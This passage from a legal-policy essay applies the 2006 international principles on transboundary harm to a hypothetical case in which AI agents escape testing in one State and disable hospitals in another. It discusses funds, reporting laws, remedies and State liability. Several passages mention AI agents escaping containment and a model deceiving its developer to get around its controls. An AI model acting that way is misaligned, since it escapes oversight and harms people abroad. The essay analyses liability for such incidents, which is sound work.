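The fund under paragraph 4 could be a common pool to which operators contribute. It could also take money from those who benefit directly from the activity, as the oil funds do. The Commission foresaw that, for very specialised activities, the pool of operators and direct customers might be "very thin" and have no common economic or strategic interest, in which case the State might need to tax the industry's consumers instead.

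An industry fund for frontier AI would have few contributors, since only a few companies develop the leading models. If five of them contributed equally to a $1.5 billion fund in State A, each would pay $300 million. If an accident emptied the fund and the company responsible had gone bankrupt, the other four would each have to pay $375 million to refill it, and they might be losing customers at the same time. The fund would spread one company's loss over a few others that face much the same danger, whereas an oil company in one country is hardly affected by a tanker accident in another.

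Raising the money is easier than spreading the risk. A 1% levy on the revenue of five companies that each took in $40 billion a year would raise $2 billion a year, enough to build a $1.5 billion fund in nine months. A State could also follow the oil model and collect from large buyers of AI services, with a threshold like the 150,000 tonnes used for oil. This would widen the pool to banks, software firms and hospitals. Making customers who benefit from cheap AI bear part of the cost also fits the Commission's reasoning about who should pay.

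Contributors may object to paying for a careless rival's accidents. They might demand common safety standards and inspections, or resist the fund. The State could reduce the problem by charging more to companies that do riskier work. A levy on sales would miss developers that publish their models for free, so the State might have to charge them according to the computing power they use.

A national fund would cover only accidents for which that State is the State of origin. A government may hesitate to create one if its companies would have to contribute and their foreign competitors would not. Principle 7 would solve this by treaty. Tran doubts that governments will agree to pool AI risks while they are competing for leadership in the technology. Oil importers had a common interest in clean coasts and steady supplies. Governments competing over AI have less reason to cooperate, although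 a serious accident in several countries might change their minds.

### What is left for the State of origin

The last layer has the weakest wording. Under paragraph 5, the State of origin "should also ensure that additional financial resources are made available". The Commission explained that this does not directly require a State to set up a government fund, and the State need not pay from its own budget. It could impose a levy after the accident, lend money to the industry fund or join an international scheme. The Commission described paragraphs 3 to 5 as guidelines to encourage best practice and left each State free to choose among the options, so a State that arranged nothing would only be ignoring a recommendation.

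For the accident in State B, assume that State A caps the company's liability at $1 billion, which insurance covers in full, and that the industry fund has $1.5 billion.

| Source of money | Clearly covered losses only | With lost business included |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | $4 billion | $20 billion |
| Company's insurance | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Industry fund | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
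| Left for State A to arrange | $1.5 billion | $17.5 billion |

Under the principles, State A should ensure that the $1.5 billion is available. People in State B would feel they had lost something closer to $17.5 billion, but paragraph 5 does not clearly cover the lost business.

If State A did nothing, the claimants would have to share $2.5 billion. If that money were divided in proportion to the clearly covered claims, a family that had lost $2 million would receive $1.25 million. The family would receive only $250,000 if shops and offices could also claim for lost business on the same terms. Principle 4 sets no order of priority, but State A's law could require that injured people and bereaved families be paid first.

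Nuclear power is a precedent for using public money as the last layer of compensation. Under the 1997 treaty on nuclear damage, the operator's liability must normally be at least 300 million SDR, or about $410 million. A companion convention provides a further sum, which the Commission noted might exceed $1 billion. Tran points out that States often have to cover losses above the limits of private insurance, sometimes as a reinsurer of last resort, insuring the insurers. Governments agreed to provide public money for nuclear damage partly because they wanted nuclear electricity, and they knew where every reactor was and who ran it.

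A large economy could manage a $1.5 billion payment. A small country with one successful AI company might find it a serious burden, and so might a country that only hosted the data centre, if a court treated it as the State of origin. The Commission accepted that States at different stages of economic development might need different arrangements. Such arrangements are fair to poorer States of origin but leave their neighbours less protected. An international fund would help most where the State of origin is small or poor.

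### Whether a State guarantee subsidises risk

A government's promise to cover the last part of the bill is valuable to the developer. If the chance of an accident that uses up the whole $1.5 billion is one in 1,000 a year, the promise costs taxpayers an expected $1.5 million a year. At one in 100, the expected cost is $15 million. If the developer pays nothing for this protection, its services are cheaper than they should be, and it may take on more risk. The Commission recognised the basis of this objection when it explained that the polluter-pays principle originally aimed to prevent governments from distorting trade by subsidising the costs of pollution.

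Tran also objects that it is harder to justify having taxpayers underwrite the risks of a private AI company than to justify public support for vaccination or renewable energy, which clearly benefit everyone. A person who never uses AI could fairly ask why her taxes should protect a company that had lost control of its agents.

The objection does not account for who would otherwise pay. In the State B case, the company's liability is capped at $1 billion whether or not State A promises funding. The cap weakens the company's incentive to be careful, while State A's promise determines whether its taxpayers or State B's hospitals bear the remaining loss. Without a guarantee, foreign victims subsidise the developer, and they have no vote in the country that licensed it. Even without a cap, the same happens once the company's money runs out.

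A guarantee might still increase risk indirectly. Banks, customers and neighbouring governments may tolerate a dangerous activity more readily if they expect a treasury to pay for an accident. The State can limit this effect by keeping the operator's own share of the loss high and charging an annual fee for the guarantee, ideally equal to its expected cost. But State A would have as much trouble estimating that cost as private insurers do, and the industry would press it to set the fee too low.

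Governments can also pay first and recover the money afterwards. Superfund, created by an American law of 1980, uses taxes to clean up contaminated sites, and the government then claims the costs from the companies responsible. State A could likewise pay the hospitals quickly and recover what it could later. It would recover little from a company that was bankrupt or had reached its liability cap, so it would have to collect the rest through a levy on other developers and their customers. They could reasonably object, since most of them would have had nothing to do with the accident, but the hospitals could also reasonably object if nobody paid them.

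## Emergency response and victims' access to remedies

The hospitals in State B benefit from the money State A sets aside only if they can bring a claim for it, and their losses depend partly on how quickly somebody warns them. Principle 5 covers what governments should do during an emergency, and Principle 6 covers the courts and procedures victims can use afterwards.

### The first hours

Principle 5 applies when an incident causes or is likely to cause transboundary damage, so the State of origin should act before the harm crosses the border. Its wording is firmer for some steps than for others.

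| Step | Who acts | Verb | In the State B case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | State of origin | shall | State A warns every country the agents may reach |
| Respond | State of origin, with the operator | shall | State A makes sure the company stops the agents |
| Consult | State of origin | should | The two governments agree how to contain the attack |
| Limit the damage | Affected States | shall | State B disconnects networks and moves patients |
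| Seek outside help | All States concerned | should | They ask other governments for specialists |

The State of origin must obtain the facts from the operator, then tell the other States what damage to expect and how they can protect themselves. It need not wait until it knows everything. The 2001 prevention articles contain a similar duty to warn "without delay", which the International Law Commission took to mean immediately upon learning of the emergency.

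The International Law Commission probably wrote "shall" here because it thought States already had a duty to warn one another. It cited the lawyer Phoebe Okowa, who traced the duty to two judgments of the International Court of Justice. In one, the 1949 Corfu Channel case, British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, and the Court held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and gave no warning. Okowa also thought that the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents confirmed existing customary law. A government that failed to warn others of an emergency it knew about might therefore break binding law, even if the 2006 principles are not themselves binding.

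The State normally responds before anyone has established who was to blame. The operator has the primary responsibility for emergency plans and is best placed to explain what happened. If the operator cannot respond, the State has to arrange for someone else to do so. This may not work for AI. Although a fire brigade can fight a chemical fire without the owner's help, few governments could find and stop a company's agents on the company's own servers. State A would therefore need to settle shutdown procedures in advance, and article 16 of the prevention articles requires contingency plans, including early warning systems.

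Affected States have to limit the damage too. In a 1997 judgment on a dam dispute between Hungary and Slovakia, the International Court of Justice considered a principle under which a State that fails to limit its losses cannot claim for the part it could have avoided. The Court was discussing a breach of treaty, but the Commission relied on the passage for accidents as well. The principles do not settle whether a private hospital should lose compensation because its government reacted slowly. Reducing only the government's own claim would be fairer, since the hospital could not make the government act faster.

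### What a warning about AI would have to contain

The nuclear convention requires a government to report the time, place and nature of the accident, its cause and likely development, the character of the radioactive release, the weather and the protective measures taken. A comparable notice about escaped agents would include the identity of the model, when the agents got out, what access they had gained, which software weaknesses they were using and whether any were still running. It would also describe the traces they leave, so that a hospital could look for them on its own network.

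The company may object that some of this is a trade secret. The prevention articles let a State withhold industrial secrets and information vital to its national security. But the Commission applied that exception to earlier stages, when governments exchange information about a planned activity and inform the public, and not to emergency warnings, for which article 17 requires "all relevant and available information".

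A better reason for caution is that criminals could use a description of an unrepaired weakness. If the agents could reach almost any country, State A would have to share the description with almost every government. State A could reasonably send defensive advice to everyone at once and give the technical details first to the countries under attack.

None of this happens if State A does not know about the incident. Developers sometimes discover incidents late. Anthropic, for example, did not find a January incident until August. Governments therefore need laws that require companies to report incidents.

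### Which reporting duties exist, and whether they cross borders

California and the European Union already require some developers to report incidents, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline in article 55 |
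| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "critical safety incidents", which include a loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of property damage. The deaths in State B would qualify, because the definition does not require the victims to be in California.

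A break-in that injured nobody, such as the one at Hugging Face, would probably qualify for reporting only if the model had deceived its developer to get around its controls. The deception must also have made a catastrophe materially more likely and must not have occurred in a test designed to provoke it. Most near misses would therefore go unreported, although they may be the most useful warnings for other countries. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine safety-critical industries, treats near-miss reporting as one of the main design choices.

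Neither American law requires anyone to tell a foreign government. California's office may pass reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, according to the law's text on CounselStack. New York's rule, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), lets the state's office send them to "other governmental entities", which could include a foreign ministry, but doesn't require it to. When lives are in immediate danger, both laws require the developer to alert an "appropriate" authority. A company might decide that this means State B's emergency service, but it could probably also comply by calling the local police.

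International law treats the acts of a U.S. state such as California as acts of the United States. If California's office knew that AI agents were attacking hospitals abroad and nobody warned those countries, then under the Corfu Channel reasoning their governments could argue that the United States had known and failed to warn them. The argument is untested, but it gives Washington a reason to want reports of such attacks forwarded quickly.

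EU law does apply to developers outside the EU. Article 55 of the AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (quoted in act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). An American developer that supplies such a model in Europe therefore has to report serious incidents to a foreign regulator. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure (DLA Piper 2025). A blackout that engineers repaired within a week might not count as irreversible, but the deaths in State B would be enough to make it a serious incident. A separate duty to report incidents involving high-risk AI systems depends on rules that the EU has postponed.

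The Act's reach is disputed. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI has filed one serious-incident report, which Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, thinks the Act may not have required. OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, when a European Commission spokesperson spoke to the news site Euractiv, but the AI Office already knew about it and was in contact with the company.

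In October 2026 the EU AI Office requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises a Euronews story. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act applies. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that companies still decide how, when and what to report after such breakouts.

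The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes a private agreement under which Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other firms share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. It is unclear how the firms use the agreement.

A government outside the EU thus has no guarantee of hearing about an incident at an American laboratory. The existing laws would need only a modest change to meet principle 5(a), such as requiring the office that receives a report to forward it, in confidence, whenever people abroad are in danger.

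### Equal access and its weakness

Under principle 6, States "shall" give their courts and administrative bodies the power to hear claims over transboundary damage and to provide prompt, adequate and effective remedies. Foreign victims "should" have remedies in the State of origin that are no worse than those for domestic victims of the same incident. Under principle 8, States "shall" apply the principles, and any laws that implement them, without discrimination on grounds such as nationality, domicile or residence.

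Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden had gone further in 1974. Under their convention, a Dane harmed by a Swedish factory can challenge the factory's permit in Sweden and claim compensation on terms at least as favourable as those Swedish law gives Swedes. The Commission thought this was possible because the Nordic countries had largely the same environmental standards.

Elsewhere, even procedural equality is incomplete. The commentary to the prevention articles accepts that a State may require foreigners to post a bond for court costs before they sue. But the 2006 commentary cites two scholars who list such bonds and the denial of legal aid among the obstacles that States should remove.

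A more serious weakness is that equal access does little for foreign victims if domestic victims have no adequate remedy either, as the Commission acknowledged. New York's reporting law gives victims no right to sue under it, as IRMI, an insurance publisher, notes. A patient in Albany and a patient in Nairobi would both have to rely on ordinary liability law for compensation.

Suppose State A exempted AI developers from liability to stop them from moving abroad. Patients in State B could not complain of discrimination, because patients in State A could not sue either. But patients in State A, unlike those in State B, could vote out the government that granted the exemption. The Commission wrote that operators should not be able to seek out "safe-havens", and principle 4 and the first paragraph of principle 6 call for a minimum standard of compensation, though states can ignore that standard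 without breaking the rule of equal treatment.

### Where victims sue, and what they have obtained

Paragraph 3 leaves victims free to sue outside the State of origin. Several treaties let them choose between the place of the harmful act, the place of the damage and the place where the operator is based. State B's hospitals would often prefer their own courts, where they know the law and the language. The company might reply that it could not have foreseen damage in State B, which can prevent victims from suing where the damage occurred. That would be hard to argue for agents with internet access.

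The choice of court does not settle which country's law applies. Some legal systems, including several in Europe, use the law most favourable to the victim, while American courts tend to use the law of the place most closely connected with the event and the parties. The Commission recognised that these differences could be a serious obstacle for poor victims without expert lawyers, but did not propose a rule.

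Earlier victims of cross-border and multinational accidents used several routes.

| Accident | How victims claimed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amoco Cadiz oil spill, 1978 | French claimants sued in the United States | About $85 million at trial, in litigation lasting 13 years |
| Salt from French potash mines in the Rhine | Dutch market gardeners sued in the Netherlands in 1974 | Settlement of about $2 million in 1988 |
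| Ixtoc I oil-rig blowout off Mexico, 1979 | The US government settled with the American owner of the rig | $4.14 million, against estimated losses of more than $400 million |
| Sandoz chemical fire on the Rhine, 1986 | Private settlements with the company | More than 1,000 claims for 36 million German marks |
| Bhopal gas leak, 1984 | An American court dismissed the claims, and the case moved to India | Settlement of $470 million |

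The litigated cases were slow. The Dutch gardeners waited 14 years, and water companies' claim over the same salt failed in France because they could not prove a sufficient causal link. Settling out of court avoids much of the delay but can produce very little money. The Ixtoc payment covered about 1% of the estimated losses, and the parties never decided who was liable. Sandoz is the most encouraging example because it settled many claims, including claims for the fishing industry's lost income. But most of that money went to governments, so it is weak evidence that private victims did well.

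The Commission concluded that either governments and victims' representatives should negotiate a settlement or victims should have equal access to the courts. Paragraph 4 also allows States to provide for quick and cheap international claims procedures, and the Commission suggested the Gulf War claims body as a model. A joint claims commission would suit the State B case, where thousands of patients would otherwise have to prove the same facts about the same agents. India combined the Bhopal claims by statute, which gave the victims one strong negotiator but meant that the government settled on their behalf. State B could give victims more control by letting them reject their share and sue separately.

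### Getting the logs and test records

The hospitals' best evidence of causation is in the company's logs. Under paragraph 5, States should guarantee "appropriate" access to information relevant to claims. The Commission's examples include the nature of the risk, the safety standards, the operator's insurance and the bodies that handle complaints. These would help a victim decide whether and where to sue, but they do not include records from the night of the accident. A State may also refuse disclosure if it explains its grounds and how to seek a review.

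Incident reports will not help much either. California requires them to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The public cannot obtain them through records requests, and CalMatters (2025) points out that even legislators' copies may have trade secrets removed. The law's reporting rules do not require a developer to preserve its agents' logs. The law lets anyone, not only Californians, submit a report through a portal run by Cal OES, the state's emergency office, but a hospital that does so gains no right to see what the company reported.

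The most practical route is through a court. If the hospital sues in the United States, it can demand relevant records before trial through discovery. If it sues at home, a US federal statute lets an American court order a company in its district to produce evidence for the foreign case. The judge may refuse or narrow the request, and a developer would probably object that its logs reveal trade secrets and security weaknesses. A protective order restricting the logs to the parties' experts could meet most of that objection. State A could also require developers to keep their logs after any reportable incident and to release the relevant parts to injured people abroad.

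### Collecting the money

A victim who wins a judgment at home may still have to enforce it abroad. Suppose a court in State B awards the full $4 billion of clearly covered losses. If the company earns $100 million a year from customers there, it would take 40 years to cover the award by seizing all of that revenue, and the company would probably stop selling in State B long before then. So the hospitals need a court in State A to enforce the judgment against the company's main assets.

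No general rule obliges State A's courts to enforce a foreign judgment. The Commission noted that most countries set their own conditions or follow treaties, and may refuse a foreign judgment because of fraud, an unfair trial, public policy or conflict with an earlier decision. American courts can also refuse if the foreign court had no proper basis for jurisdiction over the defendant. A developer with customers in State B would struggle to make that argument, but one whose test agents had entered State B only by accident might succeed.

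The Bhopal litigation shows how these problems combine. The American court sent the case to India under the doctrine of forum non conveniens, finding that Indian courts were better suited to hear it. According to the commentary, it did so on the condition that Indian judgments could be enforced in the United States. An appeals court removed that condition in 1987, partly because New York law already provided for the enforcement of foreign judgments. It also removed a condition that required the company, Union Carbide, but not the Indian side, to disclose evidence under American rules. The parties settled, so no American court had to decide whether to enforce a large Indian judgment.

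A cap on liability makes enforcement even harder. If State A limits its developers' liability to $1 billion, its courts might refuse on public-policy grounds to enforce a $4 billion judgment from State B. If they did enforce it, the first hospitals to collect could exhaust the company's money before families elsewhere had reached a court. The tanker treaty avoids much of this conflict by sending claims to the courts of the countries where the oil did damage and requiring other member States to recognise the judgments. The 2006 principles leave such rules to future treaties. Without one, the hospitals would often be safest suing in State A from the start and accepting its cap.

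## Whether the State itself should be liable

Suppose the hospitals in State B have used every route the 2006 principles offer them, and $1.5 billion of the clearly covered losses is still unpaid because the company and the industry fund have run out of money. The hospitals might reasonably turn to State A, which allowed the testing and taxed the company. But the principles only recommend that State A make sure the shortfall is covered, so the hospitals have no claim against it.

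Under binding law, State A pays only if it breached its duty of due diligence. If it took proper care, it owes nothing, however large the loss. The Commission could have closed this gap by making the State of origin liable for damage from lawful activities, and it considered versions of that idea for much of the period from 1978 to 2006.

### What the 1996 text offered

Article 5 of the 1996 draft by the International Law Commission's working group provided that significant transboundary harm "shall give rise to compensation or other relief". The group reasoned that without compensation, States could push part of the cost of their industries onto foreigners who gain nothing from those industries and have no say in whether they go ahead. If a State's neighbours objected to an activity and consultations failed, the draft let the State continue "at its own risk".

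The promise was weaker than it sounds, because Article 5 left open who was liable, on what basis and for how much. The working group thought that a general rule of strict liability for all losses would be "difficult, if not impossible, to sustain". The draft required the State of origin only to open its courts to foreign victims and to negotiate if the injured State asked. In talks over the unpaid $1.5 billion, the two governments would have weighed how careful State A had been and how much each country gained from the activity. If State B's businesses relied on the same company's models, State A could have offered less, although the working group did not want this factor to reduce what individual victims received. Some members wanted victims to choose between negotiation and the courts, because governments might accept a poor settlement to protect their other dealings with each other.

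The working group also proposed that a State neglecting its duties of prevention would not incur state responsibility, but could expect to pay more. The Commission later reversed this. A State that neglects prevention may now be responsible for a breach, which gives injured States a firmer claim against it. A careful State has no duty to pay, or even to negotiate about paying, so injured States have lost the vague claim they would have had against it under the working group's scheme.

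The working group found three ways that treaties divide liability between the State and the operator. The table applies them to the State B case, where the clearly covered loss is $4 billion, the company's insurance pays $1 billion and the industry fund pays $1.5 billion.

| Approach | Treaty example | What a careful State A would owe |
|---|---|---|
| The State is liable however careful it was | Convention on damage by space objects | $4 billion |
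| The State covers some of what the operator cannot pay | Paris and Vienna conventions on nuclear damage | Up to $1.5 billion |
| Only the operator is liable | Lugano Convention | Nothing |

The 2006 principles make the operator liable, as the Lugano Convention does, and only recommend that the State ensure any shortfall in compensation is covered. The International Law Commission wrote in its commentary that States accept State liability "essentially in the case of outer space activities". The space convention dates from 1972, when governments launched nearly everything that reached orbit, so they were mostly agreeing to pay for their own accidents. Paying for a private company's accidents is a much larger commitment. A government also knows about every launch from its territory, but it may not know about every dangerous plant, and it is even less likely to know about every copy of an AI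 model.

### Why governments resisted

State liability once had considerable support. At the 1972 Stockholm conference on the environment, countries including Australia, Brazil, Canada, China and Egypt proposed strict liability for transboundary harm, according to *Reparations, Climate Change, and the Background Rules of International Law* (2025). Other delegations objected, and the conference instead emphasised that a State would be responsible only if it had been negligent. Robert Quentin-Baxter, the Commission's first special rapporteur on the topic, still wanted a last-resort commitment "in the nature of strict liability" for cases where States had made no agreement or nobody had foreseen the loss. He also warned that compensation should not become "a tariff for causing avoidable harm". Otherwise, a rich State might decide that paying its neighbours was cheaper than protecting them.

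Governments have sometimes paid for such damage without admitting that they had to. The International Law Commission's 1996 survey includes the 1954 American nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands, which injured Japanese fishermen. The United States paid Japan $2 million "without reference to the question of legal liability". In 1971 the Liberian tanker Juliana broke apart off Japan, and Liberia's government offered the local fishermen 200 million yen, which they accepted.

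These payments are weak evidence of a binding rule, because a customary rule exists only if States pay in the belief that the law obliges them to, and the United States made clear that it was not paying for that reason. Canada's undertaking over oil prospecting in the Beaufort Sea, near Alaska, is more useful as a model. The private company was to provide a bond for American victims, and the Canadian government accepted liability for any damage that the bond did not cover. The government knew which activity it was guaranteeing and could have refused to allow it.

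By 2006 the Commission's members were arguing about a much smaller step, whether to say that States had a duty to ensure that someone paid. Michael Matheson thought even that went too far. In the International Law Commission's published summary of the debate, Xue Hanqin doubted that existing law obliged a State to have legislation guaranteeing compensation before it authorised a hazardous activity, since most States had no well-developed legislation of this kind. Paula Escarameia disagreed with the cautious majority. She believed that all but the most powerful States wanted a convention with binding rules, and she was confident that the principles could become one, "if not immediately then in 20 years' time", but there was still no convention in May 2026, when those 20 years ended.

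### Whether the principles privatise risk

Caroline Foster asked "Privatizing Risk?" in the title of a 2005 article on the draft principles. The State B case illustrates the worry behind that question. State A's government made a public decision that the benefits of testing AI agents justified the danger to other countries. When the accident happened, the foreign victims had only a private claim against a company, with the problems of proof, cost and insolvency that private claimants face. A government that enjoys the benefits of an activity but never pays for the damage abroad will tend to allow too much risk.

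In *Globalising Environmental Liability*, Alan Boyle (2005) criticised the same draft and attributed the Commission's choice to political pragmatism, not legal principle. He wrote that the draft had rejected strict liability, presumably meaning strict liability for States, since the draft kept it for operators. He thought the Commission's caution was perhaps understandable because it was building on modern civil liability treaties. His more serious complaint was that the draft put compensation at its centre without obliging States to provide it, which he called a "potentially fatal weakness". The Commission did not correct this in the final text.

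Martti Koskenniemi, a member of the Commission, complained in 2006 that the language of allocating losses had displaced the victim's rights. He said the principles reduced everything to finding the best economic solution, which sometimes meant leaving the loss where it fell. He still accepted the non-binding form because he thought that States were not ready for binding rules and that a convention without real obligations would be hypocritical. Matheson replied that the principles' overriding objective was prompt and adequate compensation for all victims, and that Koskenniemi should take a "rosier view".

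The critics can point to an existing rule of international law, under which a State that lawfully takes foreign-owned property for a public purpose must compensate the owner. State A would owe money to a company from State B if it lawfully nationalised the company's data centre, but it would owe nothing to a hospital in State B if a test it had lawfully licensed wrecked the hospital's equipment. State A takes the data centre deliberately and keeps it, whereas it gains nothing from the accident. That difference is a reason to be stricter about the taking, but it does not explain why the hospital should have no claim against State A.

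Defenders of the principles have good practical arguments. Making the taxpayer pay first would weaken the polluter-pays principle. Claims between States are also slow and require a government willing to bring them. Suttenberg (2016), in *State Versus Operator Liability & Nuclear Damage*, considers a German claim over nuclear damage that should succeed, but probably only after years of complicated litigation. Suttenberg adds that such a claim would conflict with the principles behind the nuclear conventions, which direct victims to the operator for compensation. Patients who need money for treatment would be better served by an insurer that pays them directly.

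The main argument against general State liability is that governments have refused it whenever someone has proposed it, while accepting operator liability in several treaties. Victims would gain nothing from a strong rule that no government adopted. This argument is convincing against a State guarantee for every hazardous activity, but less so against a narrow guarantee for a few exceptional ones, because governments have given such guarantees for nuclear power and, in Canada's case, for a single drilling project.

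### The gap in the law of the sea

In 2011, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) directly considered the liability gap in an advisory opinion on deep-seabed mining. A private company needs a State to sponsor it before it can mine the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction, and the Chamber had to advise on what the sponsor owes if the company causes damage. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a sponsoring State is not liable for damage that results from the company's failures if the State has taken "all necessary and appropriate measures" to make the company comply.

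*Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area*, the ITLOS Chamber's 2011 advisory opinion, identifies two situations in which victims could go unpaid. In the first, the sponsoring State was careful but the company cannot pay in full. In the second, the State was careless, but its carelessness did not cause the damage. Some governments argued that the State should then have residual liability, meaning it should pay whatever the company could not, while others disagreed. The Chamber held that the treaty "leaves no room for residual liability", because the State and the company are each liable only for their own failures.

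The judges then concluded that customary law could not fill the gap. They knew about the International Law Commission's work on damage from lawful acts, but found that it had "not yet resulted in provisions entailing State liability". They suggested that the International Seabed Authority, which regulates seabed mining, consider setting up a trust fund for the uncompensated damage.

Most of the opinion interprets one treaty, and an advisory opinion does not bind States. But the passage on customary law applies well beyond mining, and the Chamber wrote it nearly five years after the Commission finished the 2006 principles. It is strong evidence that, in 2011, general international law did not make a State liable for harm if it had taken due care. The judges added that the law of liability could still develop, so a later court could reach a different conclusion if States changed their practice.

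The Chamber was more demanding about what counts as care. A sponsoring State must adopt laws, regulations and administrative measures and keep them under review. A contract with the company is not enough, partly because outsiders may never see it and cannot rely on it against the State. The Chamber also suggested that the State's laws might cover the company's financial viability. Checking whether a company can pay for its accidents makes the gap less likely to matter.

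### The climate opinion and the American objection

On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice strengthened the duty to prevent harm in a unanimous advisory opinion on climate change. UNRIC's *Climate*, a United Nations summary, explains that States' climate duties rest on customary law as well as on treaties, so they bind States that have not joined the main climate agreements. A State cannot use a lack of absolute scientific certainty to excuse inaction. States owe the international community as a whole a duty to prevent significant transboundary harm, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*, a law firm's account. A State that fails in its duty may be legally responsible, according to IISD's *Historic International Court of Justice Opinion Confirms States’ Climate Obligations* (2025).

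The opinion makes it harder for a State to show that it was careful, but the gap remains because a State is still responsible only for a breach. The opinion's treatment of scientific uncertainty may be the most useful part for AI. Experts disagree widely about the risks of frontier models, and a government that waited for certainty before acting would have a weak defence if a court applied the same reasoning. But the Court was writing about the environment, and a blackout that kills hospital patients is not environmental harm. State B would do better to rely on the Corfu Channel judgment, under which a State may not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other States' rights. That rule applies whatever the kind of harm, though State B would have to show what State A knew.

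The General Assembly endorsed the climate opinion on 20 May 2026 by 141 votes to 8. Its resolution calls on States to comply with the obligations the Court identified and asks the Secretary-General for a report. Vanuatu, which introduced the resolution, told delegates that the text did not assign responsibility to any State.

The United States opposed the resolution. According to an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *General Assembly* (2026), its delegate said that the opinion was not binding and that the climate treaties were the only source of States' climate obligations. The delegate also called it "legally wrong" to hold that States must prevent significant harm to the global climate as a whole, because such a rule would interfere with each State's right to manage its own energy policy.

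This objection stops short of rejecting the duty to prevent transboundary harm. The United States relied on that duty against Canada in the Trail Smelter case, when the State Department's legal adviser wrote that "an international wrong has been committed". If an American company's AI agents disabled a neighbour's hospitals, Washington would find it hard to deny that the duty existed. But damage from a widely used model in a hundred countries at once looks more like climate change, and a government that defends its freedom to set energy policy would probably defend its freedom to set AI policy too. Most of the leading developers are American, so the US position would matter more than the votes of many of the 141.

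### A State that licenses or funds AI development

Due diligence requires more care when the risk is greater. Under the International Law Commission's 1996 commentary, ultrahazardous activities need much stricter policies and more vigorous enforcement, and a State has to keep up with technological change. If State A licensed the agent tests after a proper assessment and inspected the company's containment, it would have strong evidence that it had been careful. A State that regulates thoroughly is therefore the least likely to owe compensation, which gives States a sensible incentive but does not help the hospitals recover their losses.

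A licensing system also gives the government information. If the company had reported an earlier escape and State A had left the licence unchanged, State B could use that report to argue that State A knew about the danger and did nothing.

Funding does not by itself make a State liable. The 1996 draft counted the benefit to the State of origin, so a government that had invested in the company and shared its profits would have been in a weaker position in the negotiations. The 2006 principles contain no such factor, and under them funding matters only if it brings control. A government that owned a tenth of the company's shares but had no say in its testing would be an investor, while one that paid for the computers, chose the tests and could stop them might be an operator.

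### A State that declines to regulate

If State A had passed no law on AI, it could not defend itself by arguing that its officials had no power to intervene. Britain tried a similar defence after the American Civil War, when the United States claimed compensation for damage done by the Alabama and other Confederate warships that had come from British shipyards. Britain defined due diligence as the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic concerns. The arbitrators criticised the British case for overlooking a neutral State's duty to amend its laws if they were insufficient.

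Voluntary agreements between a government and AI companies would probably not be enough. The Seabed Disputes Chamber rejected reliance on contracts partly because the treaty expressly called for laws, which limits the comparison. But its concern about transparency applies equally to a private understanding between a ministry and an AI developer, because State B could not tell from such an understanding whether State A had taken proper care.

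Under the 1996 commentary, a State is not expected to stop a clandestine activity that it had no means of knowing about despite reasonable care. If someone secretly runs a downloaded model on a home computer and it damages a foreign water plant, that person's own government may owe nothing. The government has less excuse if the activity takes place in a large data centre, which it could find and inspect.

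State B would also have to show that State A's failure contributed to the accident. State A could argue that any reasonable law would have required only the industry-standard audit that the company had already passed, so the agents would have escaped anyway. State A would then fit the Chamber's case of a State whose carelessness did not cause the damage, and the company's good conduct would protect a government that had done nothing. State B could answer that a competent regulator would have demanded more than the industry's own standards, but it would need technical evidence.

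If State B succeeded, it could claim full reparation for the breach. That might include some of the $16 billion of lost business that the 2006 principles do not clearly cover, if State B could prove the causal link. The Chamber noted that under customary law a State can be responsible for breaching an obligation even if no material damage results. State B could therefore demand that State A regulate its developers before any accident happened, although it would then have no loss to claim for.

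### A State that is the operator

The 2006 principles come close to making a State liable for lawful activity when the State runs the activity itself. If the British government's test of Claude Mythos 5 had caused a deadly blackout abroad that met the physical condition, the government would have been the natural party to pay as the operator, however careful its staff had been. If a private laboratory had run the same test under a British licence, the government would have owed nothing unless it had breached its duty of care.

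This difference may discourage governments from testing dangerous models themselves, even though their testing can make the models safer. A State could avoid this problem by guaranteeing the same compensation to victims of the most dangerous tests, whether a ministry or a company ran them.

A government is usually better able to pay than a company, but it may be harder to sue. Under the rule of State immunity, courts generally cannot try another country's government for its official acts, so State B's hospitals would often have to sue in the courts of the State that ran the test. If the work were military, secrecy would make suing harder still. The victims might then depend on the other government's goodwill, as the people of Rongelap Atoll did after an American nuclear test exposed them to heavy fallout in 1954. Their lawsuit for $8.5 million failed because the court lacked jurisdiction.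 In 1964 the United States accepted a "compassionate responsibility" towards them and authorised $950,000 for them.

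## How far states and courts have taken up the principles

Real governments have rarely reported writing the 2006 principles into their own law, and courts have rarely mentioned them. The State B hospitals' claims against the company, however, mostly assume that State A did write them into its law.

### The General Assembly

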